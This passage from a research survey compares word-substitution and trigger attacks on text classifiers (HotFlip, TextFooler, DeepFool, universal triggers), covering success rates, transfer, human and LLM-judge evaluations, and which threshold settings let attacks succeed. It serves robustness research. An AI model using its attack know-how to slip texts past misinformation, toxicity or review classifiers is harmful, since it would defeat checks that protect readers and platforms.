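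Xu and colleagues' 2021 study also ran all three attacks well below full strength. On the attention BiLSTM, the results at 70% correspond to success rates of only 22% to 26%. Xu and colleagues say they chose low success rates so that people could still make sense of the texts. The scores therefore describe the easier cases and are weak evidence of the quality of TextFooler's texts when it fools a classifier 90% of the time.

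The 2021 study added a harder level for the same classifier, at which the two attacks reduced accuracy to almost the same figure. HotFlip cut it to 62.5% with a semantic score of 36.3, while TextFooler cut it to 62.2% with a score of 82.6. The gap in quality remained when both attacks fooled the classifier on more than a third of the reviews.

### How the victim and the dataset change the order

Xu and colleagues also report how far each attack lowered the attention BiLSTM's accuracy by changing one word per text.

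| Reviews | Average words | Training texts | Accuracy before | After HotFlip | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 22 | about 8,000 | 78.8% | 30.1% | 49.9% |
| Short Yelp reviews | 34 | 407,000 | 96.8% | 92.5% | 86.5% |
| Longer Yelp reviews | 82 | about 2 million | 97.9% | 90.8% | 93.8% |

HotFlip was more effective on two of the three datasets and TextFooler on the other, so the ranking of the attacks depends on the texts even when the classifier design is the same. Xu and colleagues suggest that film reviews are easier to attack because their wording is more ambiguous, while restaurant reviews rely on plain words such as "awful". The film-review classifier also had far less training data.

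On film reviews, TextFooler's advantage in quality nearly disappears. HotFlip reduced accuracy to 30.1% and TextFooler to 33.7%. TextFooler had the higher semantic score, 69.1 against 64.5, but HotFlip had better BLEU and fluency scores. HotFlip changed only one word per sentence, which limited the damage to the text.

The CNN on short Yelp reviews is the clearest exception to TextFooler's lead. Its accuracy before the attack was 94.3%, and TextFooler could not get it below about 87% no matter how Xu and colleagues tuned the attack. HotFlip cut it to 81.5% by changing one word per review, and to 70.8% with a larger budget. Xu and colleagues conclude that CNNs are generally more vulnerable than LSTMs, which the other attacks' results support, but they don't explain why TextFooler was less effective here.

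The 2021 study reports the same problem, but its figures for the CNN are identical to those of 2020, so it does not independently confirm the problem. In Jin and colleagues' own tests, TextFooler reduced a CNN's accuracy on IMDB to zero. The cause may therefore be something specific to Xu and colleagues' CNN or their version of the attack, so this result is not a good reason to choose a CNN as a defence against synonym attacks.

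### Time and transfer

HotFlip was the fastest of the three attacks that Xu and colleagues timed. These are the average seconds per text at the strongest setting of the 2020 study:

| Attack | Film-review sentences | Short Yelp reviews | Longer Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| TYC | – | 1.2 | 13.8 |

On the longer reviews, TextFooler took about 13 times as long as HotFlip, because TextFooler queries the classifier for every word before it starts testing synonyms. These times were measured with the classifier running on the attacker's own hardware. Against a remote service, network delays and query limits would slow TextFooler further, and HotFlip could not run without a copy of the model.

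To test transfer, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the altered texts to a BERT classifier that none of the attacks had used. On short Yelp reviews altered to fool the attention BiLSTM, BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.7% for HotFlip and to 92.8% for TextFooler, although both attacks had cut the BiLSTM's accuracy to about 75%. Xu and colleagues noticed that TextFooler changes as few words as possible and leaves the text just across the victim's decision boundary, and another classifier's boundary is unlikely to be in the same place.

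TYC's texts transferred best, cutting BERT's accuracy to 78.2%. But the texts are nonsense, which is likely to confuse any classifier, and they no longer express a sentiment for BERT to detect. An attacker who wants people to read and believe the review could not use them.

The 2021 study also introduces an attack that trains a network to rewrite reviews. Training uses the victim's gradients, but the trained network can alter a new review without any access to the victim. Rewriting takes 0.03 seconds per text, about a tenth of HotFlip's time. At the hardest level, the attack's semantic score of 67.0 was between those of HotFlip and TextFooler. Like a universal trigger, the attack does nearly all of its computation once, in advance, but it produces a different change for each text.

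### A small test with readers

Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers about texts from HotFlip, TextFooler and TYC, using 50 altered Yelp reviews for each attack at each accuracy level. They left out DeepFool because its texts were very poor. The table shows the answers for the strongest attacks in the 2020 study.

| Texts | Good paraphrase | Reads naturally | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
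|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 72% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 74% | 74% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | at most 13% | 48% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | under 10% | 28% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

TextFooler's texts did as well as ordinary reviews on naturalness, though ordinary reviews also contain plenty of clumsy English. They did worse on validity, with workers seeing the opposite sentiment in 21% of TextFooler's texts and 27% of HotFlip's, compared with 6% of unaltered reviews. Xu and colleagues say that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the review's sentiment, which makes the classifier's new label correct.

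With 50 texts per group, a figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if each text counts as one observation, so the 12-point gap in sentiment between TextFooler and HotFlip could easily be due to chance. The gap in paraphrase quality is far too large to be due to chance, though it again reflects the filters that HotFlip lacked.

The 2021 study repeated the test with a new set of texts. TextFooler again produced the most natural texts and the closest to the originals, and HotFlip did worst of the three attacks. The rewriting network kept the original sentiment most often.

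### Training on each attack's texts

Another way to compare attacks is to test whether training on their output makes a classifier more robust. In the 2021 study, Xu and colleagues retrained the attention BiLSTM with one altered text for each training example, then attacked it again.

| Attack on the classifier | No extra training | Trained on HotFlip's texts | Trained on TextFooler's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
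| HotFlip | 75.3% | 61.2% | 80.1% |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 66.4% | 74.5% |
| TYC | 75.3% | 69.5% | 73.1% |

Training on HotFlip's texts made the classifier easier to fool with every attack in the table, including HotFlip itself. Xu and colleagues suspect that the texts were so poor that they mostly added noise. Ebrahimi and colleagues did get gains from training on HotFlip's texts, but they used misspellings, which rarely change the correct label. Unfiltered word replacements often change it. If a good review is rewritten as a bad one but keeps its "good" label, the classifier learns to label bad reviews as good. Training on TextFooler's texts helped slightly against TextFooler and more against HotFlip.

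### DeepFool against TextBugger

Li and colleagues tested DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, both with nearest-word rounding, on three classifiers and compared them with the white-box version of their own attack, TextBugger. That version ranks words by gradient instead of by deleting them, then picks the most damaging of five edits, four of which alter the spelling.

| Classifier | Reviews | Fast gradient: success | DeepFool: success | DeepFool: words changed | TextBugger: success | TextBugger: words changed |
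|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MR | 32.4% | 35.2% | 4.9% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 41.1% | 30.0% | 5.8% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| CNN | MR | 25.7% | 28.5% | 5.4% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| CNN | IMDB | 36.2% | 23.9% | 2.7% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| LSTM | MR | 25.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 31.5% | 26.3% | 3.6% | 86.7% | 6.9% |

TextBugger succeeded roughly two to four times as often as DeepFool. Part of the gap arises because TextBugger can turn a word into an unknown token by misspelling it, while DeepFool has to end on a real word. Li and colleagues also chose the settings for the rival attacks. They did not compare the quality of the texts because, they said, the rival attacks succeeded too rarely.

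DeepFool did better than the simpler gradient method in only two of the six tests. Its short steps are more likely to round back to the original words, which probably explains why it changed fewer words and succeeded less often than the simpler method on IMDB.

In the studies by Li and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, DeepFool's success rate against an LSTM-type network was around 25%, but it changed only 3.6% of the words on IMDB in one study and left almost no original wording on Yelp in the other. The overshoot is a likely cause of this difference, because Xu and colleagues searched over overshoot values spanning several orders of magnitude to reach their target accuracy. DeepFool with rounding is a weak attack on text because it usually fails with a small step and leaves little of the original text with a large one.

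### Separating the search from the constraints

Yoo and colleagues isolated the search method by running several searches over exactly the same permitted changes. They repeated the test with three sources of replacement words:

- Neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, with a minimum cosine of 0.9 between the old word and the new one.
- Synonyms from WordNet, with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9.
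- Words from HowNet, a knowledge base that describes each word by its basic units of meaning.

The first and third also had to pass a similarity test based on BERT's contextual vectors. The table shows the success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Counter-fitted | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
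| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The choice of permitted words affects the success rate far more than the choice of search. With counter-fitted neighbours, switching from TextFooler's ranking to the best search raises success by 13.5 percentage points but takes more than 100 times as many queries. Keeping TextFooler's ranking and switching to HowNet's words raises success by 58 points with about twice as many queries. A paper that introduced a new search together with HowNet's words could therefore report a large improvement that came mostly from the words.

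Some of HowNet's extra successes may be invalid, since Yoo and colleagues judged the texts only by automatic measures. They set no minimum word similarity for words from a curated database, which they assumed would be close enough in meaning.

White-box access also helped little when the attacker only needed to decide which words to change. In 12 of 15 tests, ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with an unknown word worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient. Gradients mainly saved queries. HotFlip uses gradients to choose the replacement words, but the benchmark did not, and its beam search measured real scores.

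Changing words in random order worked surprisingly well when few substitutes were permitted. Jin and colleagues had found that changing random words was far less effective than following TextFooler's ranking, but they held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it ran out of words. With counter-fitted neighbours as substitutes, successful attacks changed 8.2% of the words when using random order, 6.9% when ranking words by deletion and 3.2% when using beam search. A better search therefore leaves more of the text intact, even where it adds few successes.

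### Universal triggers are harder to compare

Xu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yoo and colleagues did not test universal triggers. Le and colleagues came closest to comparing all four attacks, but they included triggers and not DeepFool. They attacked a CNN and allowed each attack to change or add two tokens per sentence. The table gives the CNN's accuracy under attack for each label the attacker targeted.

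| Attack | MR, aiming at negative | MR, aiming at positive | SST, aiming at negative | SST, aiming at positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 91.9% | 48.8% | 90.1% | 60.3% |
| TextBugger | 91.9% | 46.7% | 87.9% | 63.8% |
| TextFooler | 70.4% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 34.3% |
| Universal trigger | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Universal trigger, after a similarity filter | 29.2% | 28.3% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

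Without filtering, the universal trigger easily outperforms the other attacks. Le and colleagues say it still significantly outperforms them after they remove texts that differ too much from the originals. This holds in three of the four columns, but TextFooler did slightly better on MR when the attacks targeted the positive class.

HotFlip is another name that covers different versions of an attack, and the version tested here had weak results. It left the CNN with an average accuracy of about 70% on the MR film reviews after two changes. Xu and colleagues' version cut an LSTM's accuracy on the same reviews to 30.1% with one change.

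Limiting every attack to two tokens does not by itself make the comparison fair, because adding two words is different from replacing two. A trigger leaves the whole original review in place, which raises its word-overlap scores, but the added words, such as "charming", may themselves be positive or negative. The effort each attack takes is also hard to compare, because an attacker can create a trigger once and use it on a million texts. Researchers must also decide how long the trigger is and where it goes. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), a study of classifiers that look for unfair terms in contracts, tested three lengths at the beginning, middle and end of the text.

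A fair test would also need a baseline of simple triggers, because near-zero accuracy on SNLI is impressive only if they fail on the same pairs. In 2026, Arockiaraj and colleagues compared searched triggers for SNLI with preset words. On one group of sentence pairs, the preset word "except" cut accuracy from 91.0% to 5.1%, and the searched word "mars" cut it to 0.1%. On another group, the preset word "because" raised accuracy from 88.1% to 95.7%, while "mars" cut it to 1.4%. Randomly chosen triggers, which Song and colleagues had found effective on entailment pairs, also cut accuracy on neutral pairs to 3.45%.

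No published study appears to run all four attacks on one classifier. *destroR* describes TextFooler and BAE as the standard baselines for word replacement, and researchers usually compare newer attacks with such methods. The closest recent study is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which tests HotFlip-guided replacements alongside attacks that insert new text. It treats both as attempts to raise a model's score, so it can compare them directly. But it tests search models and reward models (which rate the quality of a language model's answers), not classifiers.

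## How human readers judge the altered texts

Researchers ask readers whether an altered text keeps its label (validity), whether it looks like ordinary human writing (naturalness), and whether it still means the same thing as the original. The test of meaning is stricter than the test of validity, because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label.

The answers can differ for a single text. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) prints several altered versions of one hostile film review. Readers rated each version from 1 to 5 for sentiment (very negative to very positive) and for naturalness.

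| Version | Wording | Sentiment | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| TextFooler | "one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen" | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Genetic attack | "one of the dullest cinema i ve always observed" | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Readers found TextFooler's version clearly negative and fairly natural, presumably because of the rest of the review. But "neatest" is close to the opposite of "dullest", so the sentence no longer means what the reviewer wrote. The genetic attack's version keeps the label and most of the meaning, but it reads like a bad translation.

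Readers can also give an altered text the correct label and find it natural even though it gets a fact wrong. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a news classifier replaced "Congress" with "Senate". The change, which the paper calls subtle, keeps the topic the same but may make the sentence false.

### Raising the thresholds until readers agree

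Morris and colleagues used readers' ratings to test TextFooler and the genetic attack, and then to build a stricter version of TextFooler. They showed crowd workers an original text and its altered version side by side, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers per pair rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

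"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" proposed that an attack preserves meaning if readers' average rating is at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one text, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They checked the grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. The paper's abstract gives 38%, presumably for both attacks together. Many of the errors are ones that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Mistakes like "can't compares" occurred 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered texts.

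To set new thresholds, Morris and colleagues first showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the words' embeddings and chose 0.9 as the new minimum. Using this minimum, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and asked workers whether whole passages kept their meaning. The average worker agreed that they did at 0.98. The stricter attack uses both thresholds and rejects any change that LanguageTool marks as a new error.

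The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. The last column gives the stricter attack's success rate with the word threshold removed and its other rules unchanged.

| Dataset | Meaning rating: TextFooler | Meaning rating: stricter attack | Success: TextFooler | Success: stricter attack | Success without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
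| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

Attack success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold caused most of the fall, and the grammar check had little effect. A better search helped only slightly. With the same strict rules on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of texts, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but it used over 160 times as many queries.

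One MR review praises a film's "clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "clever smithereens", while the stricter attack changed it to "clever traits" and still fooled BERT. Of nine reviews that TextFooler had altered successfully in a random sample of attacks, the stricter attack succeeded on only this one.

The thresholds probably exclude some good replacements as well. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that setting the similarity cut-off where the average reader agrees excludes every acceptable change that scores lower. An attacker who checked each replacement by hand could therefore do better than 5% to 15%.

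Hauser and colleagues also found that much of TextFooler's success depended on checking each new version of a text against the previous one. When they kept the same thresholds but compared every version with the original, the success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.8 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.90 cut the rate further, to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp.

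### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

Readers' low ratings for meaning suggest that many of the replacement words are not synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet instead of readers to check whether each replacement was a synonym of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. "Urge" is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

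The PWWS attack takes its synonyms from WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements examined in AG's News items, only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the sentence used. About 75% were synonyms in some other sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

TextFooler's source of synonyms did worse by this measure. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted embedding space, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. BERT's suggestions included even fewer synonyms in the right sense, averaging 0.08 with the original word hidden and 0.14 with it visible.

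These figures probably understate the quality of the attacks' replacements. WordNet's lists are short, and a word missing from them can still be a fair replacement in a particular sentence. Chiang and Lee did not ask readers to judge the 27 remaining words. An attack also filters its candidates before using one.

Chiang and Lee also tested those filters. Word similarity was good at separating synonyms from antonyms, scoring 0.980 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was poor at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one, scoring 0.627. The sentence encoder was even less useful. Antonyms lowered the similarity between two sentences no more than synonyms did, and replacing up to ten words with random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher.

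The highest similarity scores went to other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". Raising the thresholds therefore pushes an attack towards changes of tense and number, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, LanguageTool detected only 0.97 errors. The stricter attack of Morris and colleagues has a recorded grammatical error rate of zero, which means only that LanguageTool found no errors. Their showcase example changes "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT then classifies the sentence as positive. Readers would still understand the sentence and call it negative, so BERT's answer is a real mistake.

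### How the question changes the verdict

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the same kind of replacement with and without context. Some workers saw only the old word and the new one. Others saw each word in an extract of about 11 words, with the change highlighted. Both groups rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table covers 100 replacements per attack for each condition.

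| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5, words alone | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when workers saw only the words, but its score fell by more than a point when they saw the words in context. A reader who sees "recommend" and "urge" on their own can think of a sentence where they mean the same thing, but in a film review they don't. The two attacks that use a language model did slightly better in context, but readers still mostly rejected their changes.

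Small details in how the task is worded also matter. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note with an example and used pairs like this one to screen out careless workers.

From these ratings they estimated how many complete texts preserve their meaning. If q is the share of single replacements that readers accept and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the estimate is:

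share of valid attacks ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one change has a 24% chance of passing, a text with two changes 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. Overall, an estimated pass rate of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE is the basis for the paper's claim that 96–99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

No reader judged those complete texts, and the formula assumes that good replacements are spread evenly. If they cluster in texts that are easy to rephrase, more texts will pass. At the extreme, 24% of texts with two changes would have two good replacements, instead of 5.8%. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is optimistic, partly because readers become less tolerant as the number of changes grows. Either way, the 96–99% figure concerns meaning, and many of these texts will still have their original label.

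Four groups have asked readers about TextFooler's altered texts, and their results show how much the verdict depends on the question. The last column converts each average to a scale from 0 (the meaning is lost) to 1 (the meaning is kept).

| Study | What readers saw | Average | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Both sentences, to call similar, ambiguous or dissimilar | 0.91 (0 to 1) | 0.91 |
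| Morris and colleagues | Both texts with the changes highlighted | 3.28 (1 to 5) | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both texts | 2.47 (1 to 4) | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Two words alone | 3.88 (1 to 7) | 0.48 |
| Hauser and colleagues | A short extract with the change highlighted | 3.47 (1 to 7) | 0.41 |

The studies used different texts and scales, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the drop from 0.91 to 0.57 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Jin and colleagues got the most favourable result by asking about similarity, the wording that Morris and colleagues criticise. Hauser and colleagues add that paid workers comparing two long texts have little reason to look for the few words that differ, so researchers should show them the changed passage.

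Readers who judge whole texts carefully can be stricter than automatic measures. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes attacks, entered in a research competition, on classifiers that assess the credibility of texts. Automatic measures of meaning gave the altered texts scores between 0.68 and 0.86. People who sorted the texts by hand into "meaning preserved", "meaning changed" and "no sense" put only 11% in the first group. One bad replacement is enough to spoil a text for a reader, but an automatic score averages it with everything that stayed the same.

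In some studies, readers choose the better of two altered versions instead of rating each on a fixed scale. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two linguists compared pairs of versions for meaning and naturalness. This method reliably ranks two attacks, but even the better one may produce poor text.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

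In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, with 378 adults and over 3,000 original and altered texts. The texts came from IMDB, MR and Yelp and had at most 50 words. Nine attacks produced the altered texts, all of which had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. There were 136 native or bilingual English speakers among the participants, 183 with professional proficiency and 59 with limited proficiency.

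Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. For each text, they chose the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and guessed which ones. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

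The paper reports that readers disagreed with the dataset's label for 28.14% of the altered texts. They also disagreed with it for 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

Human readers flagged 60.33% of the altered texts as computer-altered and wrongly flagged 21.43% of the unaltered texts. Readers found 52.38% of the altered words when they knew the number of changes. Without that information, they found 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they had flagged.

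| Attack | Original label | Flagged as altered | Altered words found, number known | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
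| Greedy synonyms (2018) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% | 52.38% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – | – |

CLARE, BAE and BERT-Attack all use a masked language model. FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack. The study left out HotFlip because the available version did not work with BERT-type models.

Texts altered by BAE and CLARE kept their original label barely more often than chance, yet readers flagged them as altered less often than texts from most other attacks. Their sentences are fairly convincing but often no longer express the original opinion. TextFooler's texts kept their label at a rate not significantly lower than that of unaltered reviews, but readers thought most of them looked altered. A developer who used BAE's success rate to measure a classifier's mistakes would count many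 correct answers as errors.

The comparison favours FGA and IGA, which never change more than 20% of a text's words. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants texts with from a few per cent to 40% of their words changed, with each level of change about equally represented where enough texts existed. Readers grew more suspicious as more words changed, so FGA's low figure of 46.5% may be partly due to its 20% cap. The share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

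Unclear meaning was the best clue to tampering. Readers flagged 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Dyrmishi and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that readers were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors. This may be a coding mix-up. The question was whether the text followed the rules of grammar, so "no" meant it contained errors. Readers flagged 73.0% of the texts marked "no" and 44.6% of those marked "yes", as one would expect if bad grammar makes people suspicious.

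Two separate groups of readers noticed roughly three in five of TextFooler's changes to short reviews. In a test by Morris and colleagues, crowd workers flagged 57% of TextFooler's MR sentences and 18.6% of the originals. In a later study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers detected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and wrongly flagged 21.4% of ordinary ones.

Readers detect adversarial texts far too unreliably for a site to depend on them as a defence. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were adversarial, then at the average rates in the 2023 study, readers would flag 60 of them, along with about 2,120 of the 9,900 genuine reviews. Fewer than 3% of the flagged reviews would be adversarial. Ordinary visitors would probably catch fewer adversarial reviews, because the study's participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), which studies toxic text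 with altered lettering, also acknowledges that its participants may have found more harmful language because they knew they were looking for it.

Longer and more formal texts may hide changes better. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and asked people with experience of academic writing to find the alterations. These readers found synonym replacements hard to detect even after they learned that the paper had been attacked. A few odd words are easier to miss in a scientific paper than in a 20-word film review, and readers may take them for jargon.

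### When people write the adversarial texts

Mozes and colleagues asked whether people could do better than the algorithms under the same rules. They recruited 43 crowd workers to alter IMDB reviews one word at a time, without adding or deleting any. The workers saw how each change affected a RoBERTa classifier with 93.8% accuracy, and the interface highlighted the words that most influenced its predictions. After some practice, each worker altered four reviews while trying to preserve the meaning and the grammar.

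Four algorithms then attacked the same 170 reviews. A separate group of readers rated the sentiment and naturalness of all the resulting texts. The last three columns of the table cover only the successful texts that kept their original sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Words changed | Queries | Fall in naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 10.9 | 0.50 |
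| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 | −0.16 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 | 0.20 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 | 0.67 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 | 0.17 |

Multiplying the first two results gives the approximate share of all reviews for which an attacker both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. This share was 28% for people, 33% for the genetic attack, 35% for BAE, 82% for particle swarm and 92% for TextFooler. TextFooler's texts lost the most naturalness, but none of the algorithms differed significantly from people in how much naturalness their texts lost.

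The workers had fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews in a practice round with no rules about meaning or grammar. With the rules, they fooled it on 49%, and the sentiment still changed in many of these reviews. They may have changed the opinion because that is the simplest way to change the classifier's answer. Researchers with experience of language processing succeeded even less often than the crowd workers. This suggests that good one-word-at-a-time changes are hard to find, but it doesn't show that they are rare, because nobody can try thousands of combinations by hand.

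The low query count that Mozes and colleagues emphasise, 10.9, excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting. Highlighting takes about one query per word, or some 215 for an IMDB review of average length. With those included, people needed nearly as many queries as BAE. They were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes for four reviews.

BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of these reviews but only 55% of the texts in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The length of the texts probably explains much of the gap. BAE changed 4% of the words in a full IMDB review, which leaves plenty of evidence of the reviewer's opinion. In a text of under 50 words, one changed adjective may be the only word that expressed the writer's opinion. Text length also helps explain why attack papers that test long reviews report such good results. *TF-Attack* (2024), for example, reports that people correctly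 labelled 93% of original IMDB reviews and 87% of altered ones.

### Language models as judges

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so recent papers often ask a language model to judge the altered texts. *LBA* uses GPT-4o to check whether texts from label-only attacks are fluent and have kept their meaning, and also has people label the texts. GPT-4o gave some attacks low fluency scores. Its scores for HQA-Attack's texts ranged from 13% on one dataset to 50% on another.

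Whether such judges can replace people depends on how well they agree with them. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 82% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

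*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on 150 altered texts with those of two people. On whether the meaning had stayed the same, the model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. These attacks rephrase questions for chatbots, so the result may not hold for the broken sentences that many attacks on classifiers produce.

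Language models and people can disagree in consistent ways about stranger texts. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) compared language models with three experts on documents built to mislead search engines, some of them with HotFlip. On one question, the models were stricter than the experts and answered "no" whenever they were unsure. On another, they were more lenient, especially with documents that repeated the same keywords, because they often mistook repetition for similarity of meaning. HotFlip doesn't deliberately repeat keywords, but any gradient search can produce odd strings of words, and a judge that overrates them would make the attack look better than it is.

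A single model's rating is also weak evidence of naturalness when a similar model wrote the text. *Q-FAKER*, which uses a language model to generate its adversarial sentences, reports ratings from both ChatGPT and four people. On one dataset, the people correctly labelled 82% of the adversarial sentences and 84% of the originals, and rated the adversarial ones slightly more natural (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.93). Generated text may therefore avoid the clumsiness of word-by-word replacement, but four readers chosen by the attack's developers are too few to confirm this.

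### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Many papers define an adversarial text as one whose changes readers won't notice. Jin and colleagues refer to "imperceptible alterations", and *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) makes imperceptibility a necessary condition. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts visible errors only when the purpose is to train a more robust model, arguing that people and grammar checkers would catch them in real use.

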